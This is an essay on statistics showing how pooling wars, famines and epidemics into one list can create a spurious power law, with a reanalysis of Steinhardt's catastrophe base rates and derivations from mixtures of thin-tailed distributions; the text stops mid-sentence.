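# Spurious power laws from pooling different kinds of catastrophe

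## Death tolls, heavy tails and a list of 85 catastrophes

In a power law, events get rarer at a fixed rate as they get bigger. If events ten times as large are a tenth as common at one point on the scale, they are a tenth as common at every other point. Scientists have reported power laws for earthquakes, city populations, wars and many other things, and the pattern also tends to appear in lists of historical disasters that combine wars, plagues and famines. Fitting a single curve to such a list is an example of pooling, which means treating events from several processes as draws from one distribution. A process here is a mechanism that produces one kind of event, with its own rate and distribution of sizes. Pooling can create a power law even when none of the contributing processes follows one. Such a power law is spurious, and extending it to disasters larger than any on record can give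 badly wrong estimates.

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt (2023) compiled a list of this kind. Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to know how often very large disasters happen. He starts from a reference class, the set of past events from which a forecaster takes a base rate for a new event. He distrusts forecasts that start from a story, since most stories are too specific to be probable.

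He wrote a script that merged five Wikipedia lists, covering wars, forced labor, famines, epidemics and natural disasters. It divided each death toll by the world population at the start of the event and kept every event that reached 0.1%. That left 85 events: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labor and 3 natural disasters. (The Taiping Rebellion appears twice, once as a war and once as a famine.) He left out genocides because the war figures already include many of their deaths, and technological disasters because their tolls were far smaller. A stricter set keeps only the 17 events that lasted less than a decade and killed at least 1% of the world population.

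Steinhardt found that the frequency of catastrophes killing more than 1% of humanity falls roughly as 1/r, where r is the share killed. His rates are two events a century at 1% and one every five centuries at 10%. The second rate implies about a 5% chance over 25 years, to which he adds 10 percentage points for AI.

Steinhardt's numbers are exceedance rates, meaning that they count events of a given size and above. His phrase "the probability of a catastrophe with a death rate of r" could also refer to events of about size r. But eleven of the 17 strict events fall after 1500, and eleven events in a little over 500 years is 0.02 a year, so the 1% figure covers everything at or above 1%. The other reading also fits the data poorly. If the density of events at size r fell as 1/r, there would be as many events between 10% and 100% as between 1% and 10%, and eight or nine of the 17 should have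 killed more than a tenth of humanity, but only two did.

### The list as a curve

The exceedance probability S(x) is the probability that an event is larger than x. We can estimate it from a list of events as the share larger than x. The exceedance rate is S(x) multiplied by the number of events per year. If 0.02 events a year exceed 1%, and one in ten of those exceeds 10%, the rate above 10% is 0.002 a year.

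Steinhardt's *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, a draft of the same essay, gives the death rate of each strict event, so anyone can redo the count.

| Share of world population killed | Events at or above | Events expected if S falls as 1/r | Which events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 | 17 | 8 famines, 5 epidemics, 4 wars |
| 1.5% | 7 | 11.3 | 4 epidemics, 2 wars, 1 famine |
| 2% | 5 | 8.5 | 3 epidemics, 2 wars |
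| 4% | 3 | 4.3 | 2 epidemics, 1 war |
| 10% | 2 | 1.7 | 2 epidemics |

(The text of the essay has 5 wars and 4 epidemics in the strict set, while the draft's table has 4 and 5.)

A log-log plot puts S(x) on the vertical axis and x on the horizontal one, both on logarithmic scales, so that every factor of ten takes up the same length. A power law has the form

S(x) = (x / x_min)^(−α), for x above some minimum x_min.

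Taking logarithms gives log S = −α · log(x / x_min), a straight line with slope −α. The tail exponent is α, and a smaller α means a heavier tail, with more very large events. Steinhardt's 1/r line has α = 1. The minimum, x_min, matters because few real quantities follow a power law down to their smallest values. The physicist Newman admits in his review, *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, that choosing x_min requires a sometimes imprecise judgement.

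Many other curves also fall from left to right. A distribution is thin-tailed if S falls at least as fast as an exponential, and the standard example is the exponential distribution itself, S(x) = e^(−x/m). On a log-log plot it bends downward and soon falls steeply. If events above 1% followed an exponential and exceeded 1% by one percentage point on average, about one in 8,000 of them would pass 10%, compared with one in ten on Steinhardt's line.

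The lognormal distribution is much harder to distinguish from a power law. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the bell curve. The distribution falls more slowly than any exponential, so it isn't thin-tailed by the definition above, but it eventually falls faster than any power law. For a lognormal with a median of 0.1% and a standard deviation of one factor of ten, S drops about threefold between 0.1% and 1%, sevenfold between 1% and 10%, and seventeenfold between 10% and 100%. The curve keeps getting steeper, but so gradually that a short stretch of it, with a dozen scattered points, can easily look like a straight line.

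Steinhardt's data bend in this way, and his fit fails below 1%. The 1/r line implies 0.2 events a year at 0.1%, but he counted 0.08. The rate therefore falls fourfold from 0.1% to 1% and, according to the fit, tenfold from 1% to 10%. He suggests that the true distribution may be lognormal, or that smaller disasters may be missing from the record.

These explanations have opposite consequences for the top of the range. If the list is missing smaller disasters, the straight line could still be correct. There is some reason to think they are missing, because the recorded rate of catastrophes jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better technology should have made rarer. If the distribution is lognormal, the bend continues at higher death tolls, and a straight line fitted to the middle will overstate the largest disasters once it extends far enough beyond the data.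 Steinhardt leaves the question open, and 17 data points are too few to settle it.

How little they can settle becomes clear from the exponent. Newman recommends a maximum-likelihood formula over drawing a line through the plot by least squares, which got the exponent of his own simulated data wrong. Restated for S(x), the formula is

α = n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min), with a standard error of α / √n.

It gives α = 1.4 ± 0.3 when applied to the 17 death rates in the draft with x_min at 1%, a bit over one standard error from Steinhardt's 1. The two events above 10%, the Plague of Justinian (541–549) and the Black Death (1346–1353), both predate 1500. The eleven events after 1500 give α = 2.7 ± 0.8. With that slope, a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity would happen about once in 20,000 years instead of once in 500. Eleven events are too few to support that estimate either. Still, the height of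 Steinhardt's line matches a count from 1500 onward, while its shallow slope depends on two much older plagues. His rate of 0.002 per year is read from the fitted line. A direct count of two such events in roughly 2,000 years would give half that rate.

The death tolls are uncertain. The third-largest strict event is the An Lushan Rebellion in eighth-century China, entered at 13 million dead, or 4.6% of the world population. Cirillo and Taleb's *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) lists estimates from 8 to 36 million and adds that the true toll could conceivably be a tenth of the usual 13 million. The rebellion would join the two plagues above 10% if it killed 36 million, and would drop out of the strict set if it killed 1.3 million. When Cirillo and Taleb redrew the toll of each of their 565 conflicts at random between its lowest and highest estimates,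 the tail exponent hardly changed. A set of 17 events is much more sensitive to uncertainty in individual tolls.

None of this refutes the power law. In *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, the standard reference on fitting such curves, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) write that researchers can usually say at most that the data are consistent with a power law. They consider it bold to declare one just because the plotted data look something like a straight line, as researchers have traditionally done.

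### Where the expected deaths lie

The exponent deserves this much fuss because it decides which disasters account for most of the expected deaths. Take Steinhardt's line at face value and compare events that kill between 1% and 10% of humanity with events that kill between 10% and 100%. The smaller kind is ten times as frequent. The larger kind is ten times as deadly. The two factors cancel, and each range contributes

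0.02 × 1% × ln 10 ≈ 0.046% of the world population per year,

or about 3.7 million deaths a year on average in a world of 8 billion. Half of the expected deaths therefore come from a tenth of the events, and on this list that tenth consists of two plagues.

The cancellation fails for other exponents, because each tenfold increase in size multiplies the expected deaths by 10^(1−α). With α = 2 the multiplier is a tenth, and events above 10% account for only 9% of the deaths from all events above 1%. With α = 0.5 the multiplier is a little over 3, and those larger events account for 76%. *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson, 2007) treats an exponent of one as the midpoint for the same reason. Hanson argues that when the exponent is below one, a society willing to spend anything on preventing small disasters of some type should spend far more on preventing the enormous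 ones, provided the power law still holds at sizes where there are no data.

When α is 1 or less and nothing caps the size of events, the mean is infinite. Any actual list still has a finite average, as Newman points out, but that average is a poor guide to the next list because a single huge event can outweigh all the earlier ones. Death tolls are capped by the world population. If Steinhardt's line continued past 100%, then once every 5,000 years an event would kill more people than exist, so the line must stop holding at some point. Cirillo and Taleb account for the cap by transforming the scale so that the world population moves to infinity, fitting the tail there, and transforming back. Their estimated mean for war deaths is finite and at least 1.5 times the average of the recorded wars.

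Recorded deaths are also concentrated in the worst cases. According to *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, 98.8% of annual conflict deaths, measured as a share of world population, come from cases in which that share is at least 0.01%. A lognormal distribution could produce a similar concentration too.

### Three ways to write one exponent

Published exponents come in three conventions, and mixing them up can turn an infinite mean into a finite one. Hanson writes the exponent of S(x), as above. Newman, like Clauset and his co-authors, uses the exponent of the probability density, the curve that a histogram approximates. Density is the slope of S, and differentiating x^(−α) gives a multiple of x^(−α−1), so the density exponent is always larger by one. Cirillo and Taleb use the shape parameter ξ of the generalized Pareto distribution, a family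 of curves that statisticians fit to whatever lies above a high threshold:

S(x) = (1 + ξx/β)^(−1/ξ),

where x is now the amount by which an event exceeds the threshold and β sets the scale. For large x and positive ξ this falls as x^(−1/ξ), so α = 1/ξ. As ξ shrinks to zero the curve turns into an exponential.

| Number reported | In terms of α | Steinhardt's 1/r line | Newman's figure for wars | Used by |
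|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceedance exponent | α | 1 | 0.80 | Hanson |
| Density exponent | α + 1 | 2 | 1.80 | Newman; Clauset and colleagues |
| Generalized Pareto shape ξ | 1/α | 1 | 1.25 | Cirillo and Taleb |

Newman's war data cover 119 conflicts between 1816 and 1980, measured by battle deaths per 10,000 inhabitants of the countries involved. His published exponent of 1.80 is a density exponent, equivalent to an exceedance exponent of 0.80, so the fitted curve has no finite mean. A reader who mistook 1.80 for the exceedance exponent would conclude that the mean is finite. The term "tail exponent" is also ambiguous. Cirillo and Taleb use it for ξ, while a co-written chapter on violent conflict in Taleb's later book, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), uses it for α. From here on, α always means the exceedance exponent.

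### A line of the process or a line of the pool

A mixture is the distribution that results from pooling. If process i contributes a share w_i of all events, and its own events have exceedance probability S_i(x), the pool has

S(x) = w_1·S_1(x) + w_2·S_2(x) + … ,

where the mixing weights w_i add up to 1. In Steinhardt's list of 85, wars have a weight of 39%, famines 33% and epidemics 18%, with forced labor and natural disasters making up the rest. His fit describes S, the left-hand side. It contains no information about any of the S_i.

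At least one process behind the list may have an S_i that is a straight line on the log-log plot, or the line may appear only in the weighted sum.

The strict set gives some reason to ask whether pooling different kinds of catastrophe produced the line. Each of its eight famines killed between 1.2% and 1.7% of the world population, while the five deadliest events are three epidemics and two wars. The kind of disaster therefore changes from left to right along the line. If famines above 1% followed the pooled 1/r curve, the chance that all eight would stay below 1.75% would be about one in 900. That figure overstates the case for a spurious line, because the famines were singled out only after the list had been seen, and because the ten-year limit removes slower famines. Even so, the events in the table don't look like the result of a single process.

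Even splitting the list by cause may not be enough, because the category "war" may itself pool different kinds of event. Cirillo and Taleb do not assume that a single process generates wars, arguing that conflicts in different centuries and on different continents have different origins. They also point out that some entries are artificial. Historians grouped two centuries of campaigns together as the Mongol invasions, so the size of that "event" depends partly on how they chose to label it.

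If the line appears only when different kinds of catastrophe are pooled, people who call it spurious can mean either of two things, and an argument for one is often mistaken for an argument for the other.

Calling a power law spurious can mean that it is false as a description of a mechanism. When the data pool unlike processes, the large events need not be small ones that kept growing, and whatever starts the small ones need not explain the large ones. For example, a study of ordinary famines would teach very little about the next plague on the scale of the Black Death. A power law can suggest a common mechanism because, as Newman shows, it is the only distribution that looks the same at every scale.

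They can also mean that the line is useless for forecasting, but that is a separate claim and it doesn't follow. A forecaster who wants to know how often a disaster of any kind kills 1% of humanity needs S and the yearly number of events. Whether S is a law of nature or the sum of five unrelated curves doesn't matter for this. Steinhardt's 0.02 a year is a count, so it doesn't depend on a power law. His 0.002 does depend on the line, in a region where only two events on the list constrain it. The list has nothing past the Black Death's 27%, so only a belief about the mechanism could justify extending the line further.

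The forecast also depends on the mixing weights staying constant. Steinhardt counts nine famines in the first half of the twentieth century and one in the second. A change like that alters S, and therefore the slope of the pooled line, even if no kind of disaster has become more or less severe.

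## How mixing thin-tailed processes produces a power law

A weighted sum of thin-tailed curves can fall as a power law if the underlying processes differ enough in scale. The simplest proof uses exponential distributions and takes a few lines of algebra. *Parameter variability can produce heavy tails in a model* (2025), a paper about how far drifting organisms travel before they settle, calls the result standard and cites a 1968 paper by Harris and Singpurwalla for it.

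### Exponential processes with different scales

Suppose that the event sizes of each process follow an exponential distribution. If the average event of a process kills m people, then

S(x | λ) = e^(−λx), where λ = 1/m.

The parameter λ determines how fast S falls as x grows. Statisticians call it a rate, but "decay rate" is a clearer name because λ is unrelated to the number of events per year. A process with a small decay rate has a large typical size.

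Now let the decay rate vary between processes. If there is a continuous range of them, a density f(λ) replaces the list of mixing weights: f(λ)dλ is the share of all events that come from processes with decay rates between λ and λ + dλ. The weighted sum becomes an integral,

S(x) = ∫ f(λ) e^(−λx) dλ, taken from 0 to infinity.

The standard choice for f is the gamma distribution, a flexible family for positive quantities. With shape a and rate b its density is

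f(λ) = b^a · λ^(a−1) · e^(−bλ) / Γ(a).

Here b is measured in deaths, and a is a pure number. The standard deviation of λ is 1/√a times its mean, so the processes are very unequal when a is small. Γ(a) is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions and makes the density integrate to 1.

Inserting this density into the integral merges the two exponentials:

S(x) = (b^a / Γ(a)) · ∫ λ^(a−1) · e^(−(b+x)λ) dλ.

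What remains under the integral is another gamma density with b + x in place of b, except that its constant is missing. The integral therefore equals Γ(a) / (b + x)^a. The two Γ(a) cancel, which leaves

S(x) = b^a / (b + x)^a = (1 + x/b)^(−a).

This is the Lomax distribution, also called the Pareto II or shifted Pareto distribution. When x is much larger than b, S(x) is close to (x/b)^(−a), which is a straight line on a log-log plot. The pool therefore has a power-law tail with exponent α = a, even though every process in it is exponential.

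The Lomax distribution is also a generalized Pareto distribution, the family that Cirillo and Taleb fitted to wars, with ξ = 1/a and β = b/a. Even a perfect fit therefore can't show whether the data came from a single heavy-tailed process or a pool of exponential ones.

### A pool with a = 1

If a = 1 and b = 1 million deaths, the average decay rate is one per million deaths, so the natural comparison is an exponential process with a mean of 1 million deaths.

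| Death toll x | S(x) for one process averaging 1 million | S(x) for the pool | Slope of the pool's log-log plot at x | Median typical size of the processes behind events above x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37% | 50% | −0.50 | 2.9 million |
| 10 million | 0.0045% | 9.1% | −0.91 | 16 million |
| 100 million | 4 × 10^(−42)% | 0.99% | −0.99 | 146 million |

The comparison is a little unfair because the pool has an infinite mean when a = 1, but the heavy tail doesn't depend on a higher average. With a = 2 and b still at 1 million, the pool has a mean of 1 million, the same as the single process. Its probability of exceeding 10 million deaths is then 0.83%, still about 180 times that of the single process.

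The last column of the table shows where the tail comes from. Farther to the right along the line, a different set of processes produces the events. Among events larger than x, the decay rates of the responsible processes again follow a gamma distribution, but with b + x in place of b, so the typical event size of these processes rises with x. Processes that average less than 10 million deaths per event produce 90% of all events in this pool, but only about one in 24,000 of the events above 100 million deaths.

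Pooling also makes disasters look as if they become more dangerous as they grow, although none in the model does. In an exponential process, an event that has already killed x people has the same chance of killing another million whatever x is. In the pool, that chance is 50% at the start, 92% at 10 million deaths and 99% at 100 million. It rises because an event that has reached 100 million deaths almost certainly came from a process with a large scale. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) derives the equivalent result for waiting times, where gamma-distributed rates make the next failure look less likely the longer one waits. The statistician Frank Proschan recognized the effect in pooled records of aircraft failures.

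A simulation from biology shows the effect of mixing without any curve fitting. In *Heavy-Tailed Dispersal Kernels from Stopped Subdiffusive Fractional Brownian Motion* (2026), particles wander at random and each stops after an exponentially distributed time. Three standard diagnostics indicated a heavy tail in the distances travelled when the stopping rates varied between particles according to a gamma distribution, and no heavy tail when every particle had the same rate.

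### Only the largest scales set the exponent

The result doesn't depend on the convenient choice of a gamma distribution. At large x, the factor e^(−λx) nearly eliminates the contribution of any process whose decay rate λ is more than a few times 1/x. Only the part of f near λ = 0 contributes much, so the rest of f can have any shape.

Suppose that f(λ) behaves as c·λ^(a−1) near zero, for some constant c. Substituting u = λx gives

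S(x) ≈ c · x^(−a) · ∫ u^(a−1) · e^(−u) du = c · Γ(a) · x^(−a),

because that last integral is the definition of Γ(a). For the gamma distribution c = b^a / Γ(a), which gives (x/b)^(−a) again.

Touchette and Beck, in *Asymptotics of superstatistics*, reach the same conclusion for physical systems, with energy in place of the death toll and a fluctuating inverse temperature in place of λ. (Physicists call mixtures of this kind "superstatistics".) However, they are wrong about a = 1, the exponent of Steinhardt's line. They approximate the integral by its peak and conclude that the tail levels off at a constant when f is finite and nonzero at zero. The exact integral falls as 1/x in that case, as in the table.

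The exponent measures how quickly processes become rare as their typical size grows. The share of events that come from processes averaging more than m deaths is about (c/a)·m^(−a) for large m, which is itself a power law with exponent a. For a = 1, this curve coincides in the tail with the curve for event sizes, so 1% of events come from processes that average more than 100 million deaths, and 1% of events exceed 100 million deaths. The pooled power law therefore comes from the distribution of typical sizes across processes, not from the sizes of events within a process. Anyone who explains a pooled power law this way still has to explain why typical sizes have that distribution.

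The spread also has to be very wide. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020), a statistics paper on combining medical studies, matches the exponent to the variability of the typical size. Its formula, for typical sizes whose reciprocals follow a gamma distribution, is

α = 2 + (mean / standard deviation)².

If the standard deviation of the typical sizes is half their mean, the exponent is 6, which is much too steep to mistake for Steinhardt's line. Any finite standard deviation gives an exponent above 2. An exponent of 1.4, the estimate from Steinhardt's 17 strict events, would need an infinite standard deviation, and an exponent of 1 would need an infinite mean as well. Neither is possible for death tolls, but a bounded spread of typical sizes can look the same over a limited range.

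The exponent gives no information about how any single process works. Johnston and Andersen (2022), in *Random Processes with High Variance Produce Scale Free Networks*, make this point with a model of links between web pages. An author adds one link, then stops with probability q or adds another, then faces the same choice again. For a fixed q the number of links follows a geometric distribution, the whole-number counterpart of the exponential. If q varies uniformly between 0 and 1 from page to page, the chance of more than k links is

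∫ (1 − q)^k dq = 1 / (k + 1),

so α = 1. If q has a density proportional to q instead, pages with very small stopping probabilities become rarer and α rises to 2.

The best-known theory of such networks also predicts an exponent of 2, but for a different reason. In that theory, popular pages attract more links because they are popular, whereas popularity has no effect in Johnston and Andersen's model. They tested their model on simulated networks of 50,000 pages and got exponents close to the predicted ones. They claim only that the power law isn't evidence for the popularity mechanism, not that real networks grew the way their model describes.

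### The condition of Powers and Xu

Powers and Xu (2025), in *Assessing Risk Heterogeneity through Heavy-Tailed Frequency and Severity Mixtures*, give a test for which spreads of scale produce a heavy tail. They write for insurers, who often need to know how much the risks in a portfolio differ from one another. Let θ = 1/λ be the average size of the events of a process, and let g(θ) be the density of these averages across the pool. The pool is heavy-tailed if and only if there is some ρ > 0 for which

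g(θ) · θ^(1+ρ) → ∞ as θ → ∞.

Equivalently, ln g(θ) / ln θ does not go to minus infinity. On a log-log plot, the density of typical sizes may fall steeply, but it must not keep getting steeper without limit.

Powers and Xu call a distribution heavy-tailed only if the mean of X, X², X³ or some higher power is infinite, which rules out the lognormal. Their theorem assumes that g is smooth and doesn't oscillate forever, but it covers more than exponential processes. Each process may have a gamma distribution of sizes with any fixed shape, including shapes with a hump, where most events are close to a typical size and very small ones are rare. This matters for disasters because few people would expect the most common kind of famine to have almost no deaths.

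The condition is easy to get wrong because a gamma distribution of decay rates sounds like a gamma distribution of average sizes. If the average sizes θ, rather than the decay rates, follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 million, then g falls faster than any power of θ and the condition fails. The pool then exceeds 10 million deaths with a probability of 0.6%, not so far from the 9% in the table. But it exceeds 100 million with a probability of about one in 85 million, compared with one in a hundred when the decay rates are exponentially distributed.

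Powers and Xu make this slip in their introduction. They describe an insurer whose policyholders have exponential losses, let the mean loss vary exponentially, and state that the pooled losses follow a Pareto II distribution with an infinite mean. That would be true if the decay rate varied exponentially, but in their example the mean does, so the pooled mean is finite. The slip doesn't affect their theorem.

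Mixtures that fail the condition can still have tails heavier than any exponential. In the example with exponentially distributed averages, S falls roughly as e^(−2√x), with x in millions. Curves like this, with a fractional power of x in the exponent, are called stretched exponentials. In *Stretched exponentials from superstatistics*, Beck studied a family of mixtures that contains both types. He assumed that the inverse temperature raised to a power η follows a chi-squared distribution, which is a special case of the gamma. Positive values of η lead to power laws and negative values to stretched exponentials. Wide variation between processes therefore isn't enough by itself to produce a power law, because the tail also depends on how quickly processes become rarer at the largest scales.

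The pooled curve alone doesn't identify the processes that produced it. Powers and Xu want to infer the spread of risks from the distribution of losses. If every process is exponential, only one spread of scales can produce a given pool, a result they credit to Teicher (1961). But they show that the same curve can also be decomposed in other ways, each with a different shape for the individual process and a different spread of scales to match. For example, a pool of exponentials is also exactly a pool of hump-shaped distributions. More data of the same kind can't decide between these decompositions, since they all give exactly the same curve. Choosing between them requires other evidence, such as the cause of each event.

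### Normal distributions with different variances

The same effect can occur in quantities that take negative as well as positive values, such as price changes, velocities and measurement errors. A normal distribution describes many of these quantities well over short periods or within small regions. If the variance differs from one period or region to the next, pooling the data can produce a power law.

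Let a quantity v be normal with mean zero and variance 1/β, and let β follow a gamma distribution with shape n/2 and rate n/2, so that its mean is 1. The normal density contains a factor √β as well as e^(−βv²/2). Integrating over β as before gives a density proportional to

(1 + v²/n)^(−(n+1)/2),

which is Student's t distribution with n degrees of freedom. *Elliptical invariance of distributions of the power type* uses an equivalent construction, a normal variable divided by an independent variable with a chi distribution. For large v the density falls as v^(−n−1), so the exceedance exponent is α = n. With n = 3, about one value in 470 lies more than ten units from zero. For a single normal distribution with variance 1 the figure is less than one in 10^22.

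Gheorghiu and Coppens (2004) argue in *Heterogeneity explains features of "anomalous" thermodynamics and statistics* that this kind of mixing explains many of the power laws found in nature. They report that Student's t describes many of them well, and they trace its origin in three physical systems: Brownian motion, the diffusion of gas through rough pores, and bubbly flow. A good fit over the measured range is limited evidence of mixing, since it would also be expected if the individual processes had heavy tails of their own. In physical systems like these, researchers can often test for this by examining a small region separately and checking whether its fluctuations are normal. Historians can't make a comparable check on one kind of famine, because they can't repeat it many times.

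Mixing has an especially large effect on record events. *Extreme Value Laws for Superstatistics* (Rabassa and Beck, 2014) derives the distribution of the largest of many draws when β varies. If β follows a gamma distribution, the maximum follows a Fréchet law, the type that arises from power-law tails. (The paper gives the exponent as n − 1 because its formula omits the factor √β. The correct value is n.) In the exponential example with a = 1, the largest of 1,000 events has a median size of 7 million deaths for the single process and 1.4 billion for the pool.

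### A lognormal spread of scales

A gamma distribution of decay rates is mathematically convenient, but nobody has a theory of why wars, famines and plagues should follow one. A lognormal spread of typical sizes is easier to justify. If the scale of a process is the product of many independent factors, such as the number of people exposed, the share who fall ill and the share of those who die, its logarithm is a sum, and sums of many independent terms tend toward a normal distribution. The review *Superstatistics* reports that a lognormal spread is a rather good approximation for many problems in hydrodynamic turbulence, where the energy dissipated in a fluid varies from place to place.

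This mixture fails Powers and Xu's condition, so it has no power-law tail. Still, the pooled curve bends so slowly that it can pass for a straight line. Touchette and Beck's approximation implies that the steepness of the log-log plot at x is about

W / σ², where W solves W · e^W = σ² · x / m.

Here m is the median typical size and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the typical size. For large x, W grows only a little more slowly than ln x, so each tenfold increase in size steepens the plot by at most 2.3/σ². A wider spread of typical sizes (a larger σ) therefore makes the plot straighter.

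Take exponential processes with a median typical size of 1 million deaths and a standard deviation of one factor of ten. Numerical integration gives these values:

| Death toll x | S(x) | Drop from the row above | Average slope over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 42% | | |
| 10 million | 13.5% | 3.1-fold | −0.5 |
| 100 million | 2.2% | 6.2-fold | −0.8 |
| 1 billion | 0.16% | 14-fold | −1.1 |

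The bend is obvious in a table of exact values but would be nearly invisible in a list of disasters. Among 85 events, the length of Steinhardt's full list, an average of eleven or twelve would exceed 10 million deaths and 1.8 would exceed 100 million. A straight line that matches the curve at 10 million and 1 billion predicts 1.2 events above 100 million, a difference of less than one event. Extrapolation produces larger errors. A line through the values at 10 million and 100 million overstates the probability of a billion deaths about twofold, and the error grows beyond that.

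Rabassa and Beck err in the other direction by deriving an exponential tail for a lognormal spread of decay rates, which would greatly understate the danger at the top of the range. A lognormal spread always includes some processes with a decay rate below any given value, so the pooled tail eventually lies above any exponential. The true tail lies between an exponential and a power law.

### The supply of larger processes

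Each of the exact power laws above needs processes at every scale, however large, in the right proportions. Andreotti, Marquis and colleagues (2025) faced this requirement in *Scale-free Points-of-Interest Distribution in a City Emerging from Homogeneous Poissonian-point Processes*. They counted shops, restaurants and other places within 50-metre circles across Bologna, and the city-wide counts fit a power law with α of about 3.1 (4.1 as a density exponent). They divided the city into clusters with thin-tailed counts and proved that such clusters can add up to a power law if their areas and densities follow suitable distributions. They concede that these assumptions are strong and unlikely to hold in a real city, and they propose a looser mixture that doesn't need them.

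For death tolls, the assumption must fail at the largest typical sizes, because no process can have a typical size larger than the world population. A largest typical size implies a smallest decay rate λ_min, so S(x) can never exceed e^(−λ_min·x) and the pool is thin-tailed. The physics thesis *Some Aspects on Dynamics of Nonequilibrium Systems* illustrates this with a large but finite number of exponentials. Their sum follows a power law over several powers of ten, then drops exponentially at the smallest of their decay rates.

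Very little has to be missing for this to matter. Remove from the pool with a = 1 every process that averages more than 100 million deaths. Those processes contribute only 1% of all events, and without them the exceedance probability becomes

S(x) = e^(−x / 100 million) / (1 + x / 1 million).

At 10 million deaths it falls from 9.1% to 8.2%, a change too small to detect in any historical list. At a billion deaths it falls from one in 1,000 to one in 22 million. Steinhardt's list has five categories instead of a continuum, so even if each category contained a range of scales, we couldn't use the straight part of its curve to predict what happens above the largest scale.

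## Why a handful of causes gives only a temporary straight line

A list of catastrophes pools a few causes, so its S(x) is a sum of a few terms rather than an integral over a continuum of scales. If every process in the pool is thin-tailed, the pool is thin-tailed too, even if its curve looks straight at first. If some of the processes have power-law tails, the pool's tail eventually follows the smallest α among them.

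### Two facts about finite mixtures

A thin-tailed process stays below some exponential. For each process i there are positive constants C_i and c_i such that S_i(x) ≤ C_i · e^(−c_i·x). Let c be the smallest of the c_i. Then

S(x) = Σ w_i·S_i(x) ≤ (Σ w_i·C_i) · e^(−cx),

so the pool also falls at least as fast as an exponential. The proof needs the number of processes to be finite, because only then must the smallest c_i be above zero. In the gamma mixture the decay rates come arbitrarily close to zero, and the argument breaks down.

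In a pool of exponential processes, the one with the largest mean, m_max, eventually dominates the tail, and S(x) approaches its weight times e^(−x/m_max). Block and Joe (1997), in *Tail Behavior of the Failure Rate Functions of Mixtures*, prove a more general result for the failure rates of lifetimes. The failure rate at x is the chance, per extra unit of x, that something which has lasted until x ends there. If the failure rate of the strongest component decreases to a limit, the failure rate of the mixture decreases to the same limit. A power law has a failure rate of α/x, which keeps falling toward zero, while the failure rate of a finite pool of exponentials levels off at 1/m_max.

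Now suppose that some processes have power-law tails, with S_i(x) ≈ k_i · x^(−α_i) for large x, and that the rest are thin-tailed. Let α be the smallest of the exponents and multiply S(x) by x^α. Every term with a larger exponent goes to zero, and so does every thin-tailed term. What remains is a constant K, the sum of w_i·k_i over the processes whose exponent is α, so

S(x) ≈ K · x^(−α).

The mixing weights affect the height of this line but not its slope.

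Greiner, Jobmann and Lipsky (1995), in *The Importance of Power-tail Distributions for Telecommunication Traffic Models*, give an example with two components:

S(x) = a·e^(−x) + (1 − a) / (1 + x)².

The mean is 1 for every value of a. When a = 1, the curve is a pure exponential, and one event in 485 million exceeds 20. When a = 0.8, one event in 2,205 exceeds 20, even though the two curves look much alike on ordinary axes.

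They add that the power-law term dominates for large enough x, however small its weight. That is true, but very few events may be that large. If the weight is one in a thousand, the two terms are equal only at x = 12, and about one event in 85,000 is larger than that. Panov and Morozova (2021), in *Extreme value analysis for mixture models with heavy-tailed impurity*, study the case where the weight of the heavy-tailed component shrinks as the number of observations grows. The largest observations can then follow a much wider variety of limiting laws than the classical theorem on extremes allows. In practice, a rare heavy-tailed cause may determine the shape of the far tail even though a list of disasters contains no events from it.

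Pooling power laws with different exponents also bends the log-log curve, making it flatter at larger sizes. For example, if 90% of events come from a process with α = 2 and 10% from one with α = 1, both starting at x = 1, the slope is −1.9 at the start and −1.1 at x = 100. Steinhardt's curve gets steeper, which can't result from pooling pure power laws that all start at the same minimum, but could happen if small disasters are missing from the data.

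### Three exponential processes

Three exponential processes are enough to produce a convincing straight line. Give them means of 1, 10 and 100 and mixing weights of 0.901, 0.090 and 0.009. Then

S(x) = 0.901·e^(−x) + 0.090·e^(−x/10) + 0.009·e^(−x/100).

| x | From the process with mean 1 | From mean 10 | From mean 100 | S(x) | Average slope from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.331 | 0.081 | 0.009 | 0.42 | |
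| 10 | 0.00004 | 0.033 | 0.008 | 0.041 | −1.01 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.000004 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | −1.10 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.0000004 | 0.0000004 | −3.9 |

(The zeros stand for values too small to matter.)

The process with mean 1 supplies 79% of the events above x = 1, the process with mean 10 supplies 80% of those above 10, and the process with mean 100 supplies nearly all of those above 100. As events from one process become rare, the process with the next larger mean supplies most of the larger events. No process has a mean above 100, so the curve falls steeply once events from that last process become rare.

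A forecaster who has data up to x = 100 and extends a line of slope −1 from there gets S(1,000) = 0.00033, which is about 800 times the correct value. If one unit of x is 100,000 deaths, the line implies that one event in 3,000 will kill more than 100 million people, while the true figure is one in 2.4 million.

The data would show little sign that the straight line is temporary. A list of 1,000 events from this pool would have about 422 above x = 1, 41 above 10 and 3 above 100, which is close to 1/x. The maximum-likelihood formula that Newman recommends, applied to the events above 1, would give an α of about 1.06 with a standard error of 0.05. That standard error measures the precision of the slope estimate on the assumption that the data follow a power law, so its small size is not evidence that they do.

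The pool's failure rate falls from 0.81 at x = 1 to 0.083 at 10 and 0.0101 at 100, much as it would for a power law with α = 1. At x = 1,000, the power law's failure rate would be 0.001, but the pool's stays at 0.01 because events that large all come from one exponential process with a mean of 100.

### Which pools look straight

The weights in this example are not arbitrary. Each process is ten times as large as the one before and a tenth as common. Greiner and colleagues work out the general rule. Let the typical size grow by a factor γ from one process to the next, and let the weight shrink by a factor θ. If the series went on forever, stretching x by γ would multiply S(x) by θ, at least for large x. A power law multiplies S(x) by γ^(−α) under the same stretch, so

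α = −log θ / log γ.

With θ = 0.1 and γ = 10 this gives α = 1. The pool is straight only if the weights shrink by a constant factor whenever the sizes grow by a constant factor. The spacing between processes matters as well:

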